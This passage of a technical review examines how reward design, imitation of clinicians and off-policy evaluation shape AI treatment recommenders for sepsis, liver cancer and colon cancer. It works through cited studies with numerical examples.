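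These are reductions of 19.6% and 12.2% relative to the best earlier method. Both figures come from past records, and no patient received treatment on the system's advice. The effective sample sizes were also small, at 860 treatment steps for sepsis and 302 for diabetes, compared with 37,915 and 5,452 for the clinicians' own policy.

The study's measures also conflict. The best earlier method for sepsis had an estimated mortality 6.6 points below the clinicians', but an estimated reward of only 3.47, compared with their 9.40. At least one of these measures must predict poorly how patients would fare.

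A simple version of Perera and colleagues' idea increases bias from unrecorded factors in the hidden-severity example, although they argue that their design reduces it. If a decision counts as poor whenever the patient dies, the system learns only from the 150 survivors. Of these, 68 had the drug and 82 did not, so the drug's share falls from 50% to 45%. Smart Imitator's second sepsis rule compares each patient with the average for similar patients. This does not help when severe and mild cases look alike, because decisions about severe cases, most of which get the drug, will look worse than average.

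Another option is to give more weight to better clinicians. *Deep Causal Behavioral Policy Learning* (Knecht, Zink and colleagues, 2025) estimates how assignment to a particular clinician affects a patient's outcome, and separately learns what that clinician would do as the patient's condition changes. Suppose that, in the same example, one doctor gives the drug to everyone and another gives it to nobody. If patients see whichever doctor is on duty, 80% of the first doctor's patients survive and 70% of the second's, so the better policy has the higher survival rate even though nobody recorded severity. But if the first doctor gets all the severe cases, 60% of the first doctor's patients survive and 90% of the second's, so the worse policy looks better. The approach therefore depends on comparing clinicians whose patients are similar. A clinician's good results may also come from something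 other than the recorded treatments, such as closer monitoring.

Another way to identify good decisions is by consensus, which does not depend directly on outcomes. Bovenzi and colleagues used this approach to exclude patients whose care fell furthest short of the consensus. In both diseases, the excluded patients were no more likely to have died in hospital than the others. Differences in how ill the patients were could hide an effect, but the result does not support the idea that unusual care is usually worse.

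### Where clinicians disagree

An agreement term usually rests on the assumption that one expert made all the decisions in the records. Ejilemele notes in *Modeling Diverse Treatment Policies from Observational Health Data* that real treatment data violate this assumption. A designer could reward agreement only where clinicians agree with one another, and use only the outcome term elsewhere.

Zhang and colleagues built a strict version of this for low blood pressure. They had 15,653 stays, described hour by hour with 123 variables, and four possible treatments: fluids, vasopressors, both or neither. The method works as follows:

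1. Learn which measurements best predict clinicians' choices, and use them to judge how similar two patients are.
2. For each hour with low blood pressure, find similar patients and list the treatments that at least 20 of them received.
3. If the list has two or more treatments, mark that hour as a decision point. Otherwise, follow usual practice.
4. Group the decision points into regions, and learn the best treatment for each region from outcomes.

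This reduced 102,844 time points to 19 regions, few enough for clinicians to inspect every recommendation. The researchers trained three policies, with rewards based on survival, estimated risk of death and blood pressure. On held-out patients, the policies had estimated scores between −0.48 and −0.30, compared with −0.67 for clinicians. Their effective sample sizes were high, at 705 to 785 compared with 1,000 for current practice, because the policies depart from clinicians only where clinicians already differ from one another. Zhang and colleagues present the policies for experts to examine and do not claim that they are correct.

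That examination revealed problems in one region where patients had already received a lot of fluid and needed a lot of oxygen. The policies recommended both fluids and vasopressors, whereas clinicians may have held back fluids to keep fluid from building up in the lungs. In the two regions with the most severe low blood pressure, two of the three policies advised no treatment at all. Zhang and colleagues suggest that doctors may have seen no way to save these patients, so the records show little benefit from treating them. The policies could also give this advice if the treated patients were sicker than the records show, because treatment would then look less effective than it was.

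Clinicians may split because either treatment is reasonable, or because they are responding to something the record omits. In the hidden-severity example, they split evenly for the second reason, and a system that relies on outcomes withholds a drug that helps everyone. Rewarding agreement with clinicians only where they agree with each other therefore removes the protection this reward provides in some of the cases where the outcome data are most misleading.

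The system could instead show the options and let the clinician choose, since a doctor at the bedside can use information that the system lacks. Zhang and colleagues suggest alerting doctors when a patient enters one of the 19 regions, so that they can compare their plan with colleagues' past choices. Liu and colleagues' sepsis system presents several viable treatments, estimates its confidence in them and identifies those that are rare in the training data. But the display must not simply repeat the confounded figures. A doctor who reads that 82% of similar patients survived without the drug and 68% with it may withhold it, unless the display warns that the treated patients may have been sicker.

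In *Influence of AI Information on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 critical-care physicians six written cases with three designs of AI information. The physicians' decisions moved towards the AI's advice, but the quality of the decisions did not change significantly. When the advice was poor, physicians improved on it more easily if the system presented it directly, with fewer options.

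### Trials and guidelines as the reference

A randomised trial avoids the hidden-severity problem, even if nobody records severity, because chance decides who gets the drug. In the example, half of the severe cases and half of the mild ones would get it, so survival would be 80% with the drug and 70% without it.

Weisenthal describes several limits to using trials for individual treatment decisions. For many decisions, there is no good trial. When there is one, it usually reports the average effect on one outcome, so it may not show that a drug works less well in older people or that some patients would rather avoid its side effects. Guidelines turn such results into simple rules, such as offering a statin when the risk of heart disease or stroke exceeds 10%. The risk calculator behind this rule comes from observational data, and a single cut-off doesn't account for differences in what patients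 want.

Guidelines can also be disputed or wrong. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that sepsis guidelines recommended more fluid on the first day than doctors gave, and that the larger amount was associated with higher mortality. That association may be confounded. They also cite researchers who disagree about whether to start vasopressors early or give fluids first. Rewarding agreement with a guideline in such a case would train the system to favor one side of a question that the evidence hasn't settled.

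Where trial results exist, a designer can use them directly in the outcome term, and elsewhere compare the advice with clinicians' choices. In the example, the trial's estimate of 10 points in favour of the drug would replace the records' estimate of 14 points against it. Both options would still have an agreement score of 0.5, so the system would recommend the drug at every weight on agreement below 1.

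## Training language models on outcomes and clinicians' decisions

Much of what clinicians know about a patient is in free text, which the sepsis systems described so far mostly cannot read. A language model could have read the radiology notes about the woman with fluid in her lungs. But it also writes its advice as text, which is harder to score.

A sepsis policy picks one of 25 dose combinations, so a program can check for a match with one comparison. A language model, however, might recommend "FOLFOX", "oxaliplatin with fluorouracil" or "chemotherapy after surgery". The first two describe nearly the same treatment and the third is vague, but a simple program can't detect either problem. RES-MR kept matching easy by requiring the model to list drugs by name. For freer answers, designers often use a second language model, called the *judge*, to compare each answer with a reference and score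 it. They also reward sound reasoning and a consistent format, which a bare dose lacks.

Training usually relies on *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same case, and each answer gets a reward R. If the group's rewards have mean μ and standard deviation σ, the answer's *advantage* is

A = (R − μ) / σ

Training makes the words of above-average answers more likely and the words of below-average answers less likely. A KL penalty usually keeps the model close to the version from the start of this stage. It measures distance from that earlier language model, whereas the divergence penalty in a sepsis system measures distance from the clinician policy.

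### Five rewards for liver cancer

*Towards Precision Therapy in Hepatocellular Carcinoma* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes HCC-STAR. Given the record of a patient with liver cancer, HCC-STAR outputs its reasoning, a ranked list of treatments and a forecast of survival in months.

Its training cases come from about 28,000 patients in SEER, an American cancer registry. The registry records tumour size, stage, treatment and survival, but not the standard grades of liver function and physical fitness that treatment guidelines depend on. The researchers therefore had a language model write a full medical record around each registry entry, making up the missing values. Three clinicians rated the plausibility of 140 of these records at an average of 4.81 out of 5. However plausible, a made-up liver test result can be related to the patient's survival only through facts already in the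 registry.

The model first learned from about 20,000 worked examples. It then went through GRPO with a reward that adds five parts:

| Part | Formula | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Process | Correct facts / 9 | 1 |
| Format | Average score of 16 required tags | 1 |
| Treatment | DCG / highest possible DCG | 1 |
| Survival | Share of 1-, 3- and 5-year predictions that are right, plus exp(−error in months / 12) | 2 |
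| Length | min(1, length limit / length of answer) | 1 |

The nine facts in the process reward include the patient's fitness, liver function, number and size of tumours, and stage under three systems. The model tags each fact so that a program can check it. Cui and colleagues want the model to reach the right answer for the right reason, but the process reward depends only on whether the facts are correct. A model that extracts all nine correctly receives the full process reward even if its recommendation doesn't follow from them.

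DCG stands for *discounted cumulative gain*, a standard score for ranked lists:

DCG = Σ mᵢ / log₂(i + 1)

Here mᵢ is 1 if the treatment in position i is on the guideline's list for that patient and 0 otherwise. The first three positions are worth 1, 0.63 and 0.5. For a fit patient with a single tumour of up to 5 cm, the Chinese guideline lists surgery, ablation (destroying the tumour with heat, for example) and transplantation. A model that ranks radiotherapy first, followed by surgery and ablation, scores (0.63 + 0.5) / 2.13, or 0.53.

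This term rewards agreement with a guideline rather than with what the patient's doctors did. As printed, the formula gives the maximum reward to any order of the three listed treatments, so it doesn't penalize ranking a transplant above routine surgery. The paper also describes comparing graded suitability scores, which would distinguish these orders. The formula also has no extra penalty for dangerous treatments. If the third treatment on the model's list is contraindicated, the reward falls by 0.23 out of a possible 6, the same as for a harmless treatment that the guideline doesn't mention.

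The survival reward scores how accurately the model predicts survival, not whether its recommendation helps the patient. Suppose a patient died after 24 months and the model predicted 30. All three yearly predictions are right, since the patient was alive at one year and dead by three, and the reward is 1 + exp(−6/12), or 1.61. The reward would be the same whether the model recommended surgery, a transplant or no treatment, because the 24 months reflect the treatment the patient actually had. None of the five parts of the total reward increases when a recommendation would have helped the patient live longer, so the total includes an agreement term and a prediction score but no outcome term.

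The forecast score also has a problem with patients who were still alive when last seen. The paper gives one formula for them that sensibly penalises only forecasts shorter than the follow-up, but the final formula for the monthly score penalises distance from the last follow-up in either direction. For a patient last seen alive at 12 months, a forecast of 60 months would score 1 under the first formula and 0.02 under the second. If training used the second, it taught the model to be too pessimistic about patients with short follow-up.

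### Why the researchers separated two of the rewards

When GRPO adds up several rewards before comparing answers, the reward that varies most decides which answers look good. The survival reward can vary by 2 points and the treatment reward by only 1. In this invented example, the model writes four answers to one case:

| Answer | Treatment | Survival | Advantage from the sum | Treatment and survival advantages added |
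|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | −0.73 | −0.15 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.4 | +1.21 | +1.82 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | −1.21 | −1.82 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.6 | +0.73 | +0.15 |

Answer 1 recommends the right treatment with a poor forecast, and answer 4 recommends the wrong treatment with a good forecast. If training uses the sum of the two rewards, it moves the model strongly towards answer 4 and away from answer 1. If training calculates an advantage for each reward separately and then adds them, the two answers get nearly equal advantages.

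Cui and colleagues run separate updates for the treatment and survival rewards, then combine them. They argue that the two signals would otherwise conflict, particularly because many survival times are incomplete. Their published comparisons test reinforcement learning as a whole, so they don't show how much separating the updates contributed.

*Reinforcement Learning In Partially Verifiable Environments for Colon Cancer Treatment Planning* tests a similar idea by training three small language models with ordinary GRPO and with GDPO, a variant that computes a separate advantage for each part of the reward. GDPO did better with Llama (0.609 against 0.571) and Qwen (0.343 against 0.199), but slightly worse with GLM (0.511 against 0.531). Each figure comes from a single training run, so the benefit is plausible but not established.

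Computing a separate advantage for each reward lets the designer control the balance between rewards, but the designer still has to choose that balance. Once each reward has the same spread, adding the advantages gives a survival forecast as much influence as the choice of treatment, which the designer may not want.

### The test on 6,668 patients

Cui and colleagues tested HCC-STAR on 6,668 patients from 12 Chinese hospitals. The treatment reward had trained the model to match guideline-based reference lists, and its recommendations matched them more closely than GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's did. Newer models have since replaced both of these general-purpose models.

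The researchers tested survival forecasts on 4,190 patients with complete follow-up and staging. They measured the *C-index*, the share of patient pairs in which the model correctly predicts who lives longer. HCC-STAR scored 0.737, clearly better than the best staging system (0.685). Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.727 and GPT-5 scored 0.722, neither of which differed from HCC-STAR by a statistically significant amount. On a second measure, AUROC, HCC-STAR was clearly better than both models, scoring 0.757 against 0.669 for Gemini.

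Three specialists also scored reasoning from different models on 60 selected cases, without knowing which model had written it. HCC-STAR scored higher than GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model, with its largest lead in completeness. The completeness checklist covers facts such as stage, fitness, liver function and tumour size. As the researchers note, these are largely the facts that the process reward trains the model to state. The lead in completeness therefore shows that the training worked, but it is weak evidence that the model reasons better in ways the reward didn't specify.

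On the same 60 cases, the model's first choice matched the specialists' consensus 79% of the time, compared with 63% for junior doctors and 67% for mid-level doctors. When the doctors repeated the cases with the model's advice at least two weeks later, junior doctors improved to 73%. Mid-level doctors dropped to 63%, and their average decision time fell from 59 seconds to 27. These changes are uncertain because the experiment included only three junior and four mid-level doctors, and no group repeated the cases without help. But faster decisions with no gain in accuracy could mean that some doctors checked less.

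One practical advantage over a conventional policy is that the model can follow a changed guideline without retraining. The researchers tested this on only one case, a transplant decision, where they replaced one set of eligibility criteria with another in the model's instructions and the ranking changed accordingly.

### Fifty-one months

The most striking number in the study is a median survival of 51 months under HCC-STAR's advice, compared with 29 months under BCLC, an international guideline, and 32 under CNLC, the Chinese one. It would be natural to assume that the 51 months come from patients whose doctors happened to do what the model recommends. But many of the survival times are borrowed from other patients. Cui and colleagues calculated the figure as follows:

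1. Assign each patient the treatment that the model recommends.
2. If the patient received that treatment, use the patient's own survival time.
3. Otherwise, draw a survival time at random from patients who did receive it.
4. Find the median, and repeat the procedure for each guideline.

Step 3 can produce a large difference even when the choice of treatment doesn't affect survival. Suppose 100 fit patients have surgery and live 60 months, and 100 frail patients have drug treatment and live 20 months. Suppose also that every patient would have lived just as long with the other treatment. An adviser that recommends surgery for everyone gets a median of 60 months, because the frail patients are assigned the survival times of the fit ones. An adviser that recommends drug treatment for everyone gets a median of 20 months, a difference of 40 months.

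The paper's methods section describes the donors in step 3 as clinically similar patients, which would reduce the problem. But surgeons turn patients down for reasons that the record may omit, such as too little healthy liver remaining after surgery, so two patients can have similar records when only one of them could survive the operation. Patients also have to live long enough to receive a treatment before their survival time can be used for another patient.

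Using only patients whose care matched the model's advice would not solve this. Fit patients are more likely to receive surgery, so if the model usually ranks surgery first, the patients whose care matched its advice will be fitter than the rest. The finding that mortality was lowest among patients who received doses close to the AI Clinician's recommendations has the same weakness.

The apparent 19-month survival gain over the Chinese guideline is also odd because the treatment reward trained HCC-STAR to choose from that guideline's own lists. The guideline often lists several acceptable treatments, so whoever makes the comparison has to decide which one counts as following it. If the model usually picks surgery and the guideline comparison sometimes uses another option, more of the survival times assigned to the model's patients come from people fit enough for surgery.

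Cui and colleagues also excluded deaths around the time of surgery. They list only 14, too few to explain much of the gap, but these are the deaths that a surgery-first policy is most likely to cause. They call the survival estimates "hypothesis-generating rather than causal", although the abstract gives the 51-month figure without that warning.

### Matching one oncologist's plan

The colon cancer study instead uses the plan the patient's own oncologist wrote as its reference. The researchers chose this over guidelines because oncologists often depart from guidelines for reasons specific to the patient, and they wanted the model to learn from those departures. They used the records of 950 patients at the University of California, San Francisco: 665 for training, 143 for validation and 142 for testing.

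The model starts with a one-line summary of the patient. It has five turns in which to request information, such as test results or the stage of the cancer, and recommend a first treatment. A judge, GPT-5.2, then gives three scores from 0 to 5, and the reward is

r = (information + treatment + reasoning) / 15 − 0.2 · P − 0.4 · C

P is 1 if the model made a formatting error, and C is 1 if it ran out of turns without a recommendation. The treatment score makes up at most a third of the total, so a model that gathers information and reasons perfectly but recommends the wrong drugs could score 0.67, though in practice the judge should also mark down the reasoning.

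The reward doesn't include patient outcomes, so an oncologist's plan is still the reference even if it failed and the patient died within months. The judge can give partial credit for other treatments, which the researchers accept may also be defensible, but that credit depends on which treatments it counts as equivalent. Its instructions give FOLFOX and CAPOX as an example, but CAPOX includes capecitabine, which doctors avoid in patients with severe kidney disease. The instructions also tell the judge to ignore doses, because the records don't state them consistently, so a model that names the right drugs at a fatal dose would not lose any reward for the dose.

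Missing information creates another risk. When the model requests something that isn't in the record, the program returns the closest item that is. A request for allergies may return something else, so the model isn't trained to handle gaps in the record.

Training nearly doubled the reward of a small Llama model:

| Model | Information | Treatment | Reasoning | Gave a recommendation | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
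| Llama before training | 2.12 | 1.88 | 1.93 | 86% | 0.339 |
| Llama after GRPO | 2.75 | 3.37 | 2.69 | 96% | 0.571 |
| Llama after GDPO | 2.95 | 3.45 | 2.79 | 99% | 0.609 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.98 | 2.70 | 3.02 | 83% | 0.512 |

The trained model scored higher than GPT-5.2 overall, but about two-thirds of the gap comes from the penalty for running out of turns. GPT-5.2 made 38 requests per case on average and failed to give a recommendation in 17% of attempts. The penalty lowered its score by 0.068, compared with 0.005 for the trained model. GPT-5.2 might have come close to the trained model if it had stopped making requests in time to give a recommendation. Apart from the penalty, the trained model's advantage is in the treatment score, as one would expect after training on 665 plans from the same hospital.

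GPT-5.2 also extracted the reference plans from the notes, wrote the patient summaries and scored the answers in both training and testing. If it gives higher scores to certain phrases, the trained model could have learned to use them from hundreds of training cases. Scoring by a different judge, or by a panel of oncologists, would give a better idea of how much of the gain comes from better medical content.

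Four oncologists also worked through 34 of the test cases under the same rules. They scored 0.573, slightly below the trained model's 0.600. On treatment alone, they averaged 2.9 out of 5, against 3.4 for the model. Practising specialists therefore earned little more than half the available points for matching a colleague's plan. They may have disagreed for good reasons, or the summarised record may have left out information the original oncologist had. Either way, a top score does not show that a treatment is the best one. A model that outscores the oncologists is better at predicting one hospital's choices, as were the sepsis policies that matched recorded treatments more often than the estimated clinician policy did.

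### A meeting's conclusion and a patient's later care

Using a group's decision as the reference can make it less dependent on a single doctor. *OpenTumorBoard* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) collects 611 cases from recordings of tumour boards, meetings in which surgeons, oncologists and other specialists agree on a patient's treatment, and uses the board's conclusion as the reference. In one case, a proposal to repeat radiotherapy was withdrawn after a specialist noticed how much radiation the patient had already received. A reference based on a single doctor's plan might have included the repeat radiotherapy.

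A judge model scores how well a simulated meeting's conclusion matches the real one, from 1 to 5. The best model tested scored 2.78. Training on the recorded meetings raised a small model's score from 1.58 to 1.67, and reinforcement learning raised it to 1.86. The real meeting's conclusion is a better reference than one doctor's opinion, but it is still a decision, and Li and colleagues don't use the patients' later outcomes.

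Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues (2026), in *CLR-voyance*, try to bring outcomes back in. They cut each hospital stay in MIMIC-IV at a random point. The model being trained sees only the part before the cut. Another language model sees the whole stay, writes a question about what to do next, and builds a marking scheme from what the staff went on to do. Each item in the scheme is worth between −10 and +10 points, and the reward is

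r = points earned / total of the positive points

with limits at 0 and 1. If the positive items add up to 40 points, an answer that satisfies them all but also includes one unsafe action worth −10 scores 0.75. As with other finite penalties, enough good items can outweigh a dangerous one.

The researchers call the scheme outcome-aware because the model that writes it can see the rest of the stay, but it mainly rewards doing what the staff did next. A separate rule excludes stays followed by readmission or death within two years, so that the model being trained learns from patients who did well. This filter does not remove confounding. It can bias the copied decisions against a helpful drug, as keeping only survivors did in the hidden-severity example. It also removes most of the cases from which a model could learn to treat people who are likely to die.

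The trained model scored 84.9% on new cases, compared with 77.8% for GPT-5. Its largest lead was in completeness, at 21 points. Its answers were also nearly three times as long (about 8,300 characters against 3,000), which Nagar and colleagues attribute to a marking scheme that rewards listing every relevant step. The model triggered slightly fewer of the negative items than GPT-5 (1.3% against 1.8%), so it was not simply listing everything. But a busy doctor may prefer the shorter answer, and HCC-STAR has a length reward to discourage this kind of growth.

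### When the model stops asking too soon

A clinical agent that can ask questions has to learn when to stop. Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, studied this with simulated patients, for whom they could calculate the best possible sequence of questions exactly. They built three tasks:

- deciding whether to renew a prescription
- working out how urgently a patient with acute symptoms needs treatment
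- adjusting the dose of a drug

In each task, the patient's true condition is hidden, every question has a small cost, and a fixed rule scores the final decision.

Training only on the final score often raised the average reward while making the model's behaviour worse. Some models learned to ask one question and then decide. In a simulated emergency with abdominal pain, the best possible policy collects four findings before sending the patient for emergency treatment, but the outcome-trained model decided after one. Other models learned actions that worked in common cases but failed in rare, dangerous ones.

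The model learned to ask fewer questions because of how training assigns credit, even though the best policy under the same scoring asks more. Every question carries a penalty, but it helps only when the answer changes the decision. GRPO gives every question in a conversation the same credit, whether useful or wasted, so asking fewer questions is the easiest improvement for training to find.

Murphy and Saenz then gave extra credit to questions that reduced uncertainty about the patient's condition. In the acute-symptoms task, this improved average results and results for moderate-risk patients in all three training runs. It also avoided the collapse in performance on high-risk patients that occurred under outcome-only training. In the abdominal pain case, the model reached the right decision after asking for four findings, though not the same four as the best policy.

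The evidence on high-risk patients is thin because the test set for this task contains only two of them. A third method, which trained questioning and deciding separately, did best on these two patients at one point in training but lost that advantage by the end. The researchers had chosen that point by looking at the same held-out cases. The method also asked too many questions of patients who weren't seriously ill.

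The credit for questions needs its own weight, which depends on the task. In the dosing task, the model asked too few questions when the credit was too small and too many when it was too large. The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the starting model. When supervised training had already taught the model to ask carefully, reinforcement learning raised the average reward by cutting questions but made high-risk results worse. When the supervised examples left out the right action for a rare emergency, reinforcement learning did not reliably restore it, even though the model could still occasionally produce it.

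This last result matters for any system that begins by imitating clinicians. If the records contain few examples of a rare but correct response, the model may not learn it in a later stage that rewards outcomes. A designer should therefore test on far more than two rare emergencies and report those results separately.

### Keeping outcomes out of the language model

Training a language model directly on patient survival is harder than training it on a judge's score. In sepsis, one result at the end of a stay has to show which of up to 18 decisions were good, and then which words within each decision. Pei and colleagues avoid the problem in a sepsis system called R-LLMC by giving the two signals to different models. It works in five steps:

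1. A language model reads the patient's measurements and gives a probability to each of the 25 dose combinations. Its training uses only behaviour cloning, so these are meant to be the clinicians' probabilities.
2. The system draws N = 8 candidates at random from those probabilities. The same dose can appear more than once.
3. A separate value model, trained on outcomes, makes two estimates of each candidate's value. Candidates for which the two estimates are close rank above the others.
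4. The system recommends the candidate with the highest value in the top group, with a fallback rule for cases in which none qualifies.
5. Another language model writes an explanation of the chosen dose.

The number of candidates acts as a mixing weight. With one candidate, the system imitates clinicians, and with a very large number, it nearly always finds the top-ranked dose, however rare that dose is.

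The chance of each recommendation follows from a simple formula. Rank all the treatments from worst to best, and let F(a) be the total probability that the language model gives to treatment a and everything ranked below it. The best of N candidates is a or worse only if all N are, which has probability F(a)^N. If a⁻ is the treatment ranked just below a, the probability of recommending a is

P(a) = F(a)^N − F(a⁻)^N

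Of the three drugs in the example of mixing weights, clinicians choose A 80% of the time, B 18% and the contraindicated drug C 2%. The value model wrongly ranks C first, B second and A third.

| | N = 1 | N = 4 | N = 8 | N = 32 | N = 8, C removed by a rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 41% | 17% | 0.1% | 20% |
| B | 18% | 51% | 68% | 52% | 80% |
| C | 2% | 8% | 15% | 48% | 0% |
| Average true benefit | 0.610 | 0.620 | 0.609 | 0.462 | 0.680 |

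With eight candidates, the system recommends the better drug B most of the time, which the weighted sum never did. But it also recommends C more than seven times as often as clinicians do, and the two effects cancel out. Step 3 might not catch the error, because both value estimates come from the same confounded records. A hard rule again helps more than any choice of N. Because sampling is random, two identical patients can also get different advice.

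The design does limit how far the policy can move from the language model's proposals. No treatment can become more than N times as likely, and the KL divergence is at most

log N − (N − 1)/N

The bound is the divergence when there are so many treatments that no two candidates are ever the same. Let u be the total proposal probability of the treatments ranked at or below the chosen one. For a single candidate, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of N, its density is N · u^(N−1), and the average of log u is −1/N. The divergence is the average of log [N · u^(N−1)], which is log N − (N − 1)/N. With only 25 treatments, candidates are often the same, so the divergence is smaller.

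For N = 8, the bound is 1.20 per decision. Over 18 decisions, the total can reach 21.7, so small departures can add up, as they did in the insulin simulator. As with a KL penalty, the system can still select a dose that nobody has used in similar patients if the language model gives it some probability.

On held-out MIMIC-III patients, R-LLMC's estimated value was 0.214 reward units higher than the estimated clinician policy's, with a 95% interval from 0.091 to 0.300. The researchers estimated this difference from past records, without using R-LLMC to treat patients. A second estimation method also favoured R-LLMC. At a second hospital, where the system chose only vasopressor levels, the interval for the gain included zero. The researchers reused the language model there but fitted new value models to local data, so they did not test whether the whole system transfers to a new hospital.

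Pei and colleagues also replaced the language model with a numerical model that proposes doses from the same measurements. From this and other comparisons, they attribute the gain to the selection step, not to the use of language. This makes sense because the language model receives only 20 measurements, written out as text with labels such as "normal", and the value model receives the same 20 as numbers. Neither receives clinical notes, so both would miss a warning in a radiology report.

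The language model makes the advice easier to review by explaining the chosen dose. The system writes the explanation after choosing the dose, so a persuasive explanation cannot influence the choice, but it also cannot show why the value model preferred that dose. If the value estimate is wrong, the explanation will still present whatever evidence supports the dose, and a doctor may mistake that evidence for the system's reason for choosing it.

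Restricting the choice to proposed doses also makes the policy easier to check against past records. Such checks weight each past patient by how well their treatment fits the new policy, and usually cap, or *clip*, extreme weights. When the value model chose freely among all 25 combinations, 91.8% of the weights needed clipping. When it chose only among proposed doses, 47–48% did, so the estimate still depends heavily on clipping.

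## Estimating a policy's value from past records

Developers first need to evaluate a policy before it has treated anyone. They have only the records of patients whom clinicians treated in their own way, and must use these to estimate how the same patients would have fared under the policy, a method called *off-policy evaluation*. Nearly all the improvements in value and mortality in the studies so far are estimates from some form of it.

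### Three estimators

Suppose 100 similar patients could have received treatment A or B. Clinicians gave B to 20 of them, and 14 of the 20 survived. A new policy would give B to everyone.

*Importance weighting* lets the patients whose treatment matched the policy stand in for the rest. Patient i gets the weight

wᵢ = Π π(aₜ | sₜ) / π_c(aₜ | sₜ)

This multiplies, over all steps t, the policy's probability of giving the recorded treatment divided by the clinicians' probability. If Gᵢ is the patient's total discounted reward and N the number of patients, the policy's estimated value is

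V = (1/N) · Σ wᵢ · Gᵢ

In the example, patients on A have a weight of 0 and patients on B have a weight of 1/0.2, or 5. The 14 survivors count as 70, so the estimate is 70% survival. A common variant divides by the sum of the weights instead of N, which adds some bias but keeps the estimate within the range of the recorded rewards. When Gottesman and colleagues applied the plain version to their sepsis data, it gave values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to 100.

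Importance weighting depends on a good estimate of the clinician policy, especially for rare treatments. If the estimated probability of a treatment is 0.01 when the true one is 0.02, a patient who received it counts twice as much as they should.

*Fitted Q-evaluation* trains a model of the policy's value. It resembles Q-learning, but instead of the maximum over the next treatments it uses the average over the treatments the policy would choose:

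Q(s, a) ← average of [ r + γ · Σ π(a′ | s′) · Q(s′, a′) ]

The outer average covers the recorded cases in which a patient in state s received treatment a. After repeating the update until the values settle, the developer averages Σ π(a | s) · Q(s, a) over the patients' first states. This method uses every patient's records, so its estimates vary less than those from importance weighting. But it assumes that the model can represent the true values, and for rare treatments the model must extrapolate. For example, if a network trained mostly on patients who got treatment A predicts 90% survival on treatment B, the method uses 90% as its estimate for B, even though few of the records involve B.

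A *doubly robust* estimator starts from the model's prediction and uses the weights to correct it. It works backwards from the last step:

Vₜ = Σ π(a | sₜ) · Q(sₜ, a) + ρₜ · [ rₜ + γ · Vₜ₊₁ − Q(sₜ, aₜ) ]

Here ρₜ is the policy's probability of choosing the recorded treatment at step t divided by the clinicians' probability of choosing it, and V is zero after the last step. The term in brackets is the model's error for this patient. If the model predicts 90% survival on B, 18 of the 20 patients should have survived, but only 14 did. The correction is 5 × (14 − 18) / 100, or −0.20, which brings the estimate back to 70%.

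| Estimated probability that clinicians give B | Predicted survival on B | Doubly robust estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (correct) | 0.7 (correct) | 0.70 |
| 0.2 (correct) | 0.9 (wrong) | 0.70 |
| 0.1 (wrong) | 0.7 (correct) | 0.70 |
| 0.1 (wrong) | 0.9 (wrong) | 0.50 |

The name comes from the middle two rows, in which one of the two inputs is wrong and the estimate is still right.

### What all three assume

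Each estimator assumes that clinicians sometimes chose the treatments the policy recommends, and that the recorded state includes everything that affected both the treatment and the outcome. In the hidden-severity example, clinicians gave a helpful drug mostly to severe cases, and the record didn't show severity. All three estimators would predict 82% survival for a policy that withholds the drug from everyone. The true figure is 70%, and records from more patients would make the estimates more precise without correcting the error.

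*Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (Spear, Pope and Sebire, 2026) applies a standard check from medical statistics to the usual sepsis data. If the importance weights are correct, the weighted groups of patients who received different treatments should look alike on every recorded measurement. Spear and colleagues conclude that either the sepsis studies have a high risk of bias or the check is too noisy to assess them, and that the studies cannot be considered statistically robust in either case.

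The noise arises because 25 treatments per step allow 390,625 possible sequences over four steps, about 20 times the number of patients in a typical sepsis cohort. Passing the check would not be conclusive either. The check can compare only what the hospital recorded, so the hidden-severity example would pass.

### Why agreement makes a policy easier to evaluate

A policy that always picks one treatment per state gives a weight of zero to any patient whose clinicians departed from it even once. If the policy matches clinicians at each of 10 steps with probability 0.5, independently, about 1 patient in 1,024 matches throughout. At 0.9 it is 35%. In a test set of 500 patients, the expected numbers are:

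| Chance of a match at each step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 18 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 | 0.5 | 0.002 |
| 0.7 | 84 | 14 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 295 | 174 | 75 |

With survival around 80%, a survival estimate from 174 patients has a 95% margin of error of about 6 percentage points, and an estimate from 14 patients has a margin of about 21 points.

The *effective sample size* extends this count to unequal weights. It is the number of equally weighted patients that would give the same precision, and *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (2019) gives the usual formula:

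n = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

If nine patients each have a weight of 1 and a tenth has a weight of 50, the effective sample size is only 59² / 2,509, or about 1.4, because the estimate depends almost entirely on the tenth patient.

Gottesman and colleagues had 3,855 test patients, but on average only 25 had a non-zero weight under their learned policy. Even under a policy that always made clinicians' most common choice, only 167 had a non-zero weight. The 25 patients' records averaged 3.7 four-hour steps, compared with 13 for the whole group, because short records have fewer chances for a mismatch. One of the estimators ranked a policy of never treating anyone above all the others. That estimator counted only patients who had needed neither drug, and they were healthier to begin with.

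Gottesman and colleagues suggest evaluating policies that spread their recommendations over several treatments. In the example of 100 patients, a policy that always gives B has an effective sample size of 20, and one that gives A and B equally often has 64.

An agreement term has the same effect, since it moves the policy towards treatments with many precedents. Wei and colleagues make closeness to clinicians an assumption of their theory. At step t, their policy gives no treatment more than κ times as often as clinicians do, where κ is at most 1 + a/t^α and α is above 1. With a = 1 and α = 2, the policy can double a treatment's probability at the first step but raise it by only 1% at the tenth.

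Developers can therefore check only policies that change little. A policy that copied clinicians exactly would have the narrowest interval but no benefit. Suppose a policy changes the treatment of 5% of patients and saves one in ten of them. Overall survival rises by half a percentage point, far too little to detect with a margin of error of 6 points. A narrow interval around a good survival rate may mean only that the policy mostly matches what clinicians already did, and that their patients were already surviving at that rate. To judge the policy's benefit, developers need an interval for the difference in survival between the policy and clinicians among patients whose treatment would change.

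### Agreement as a measure of quality

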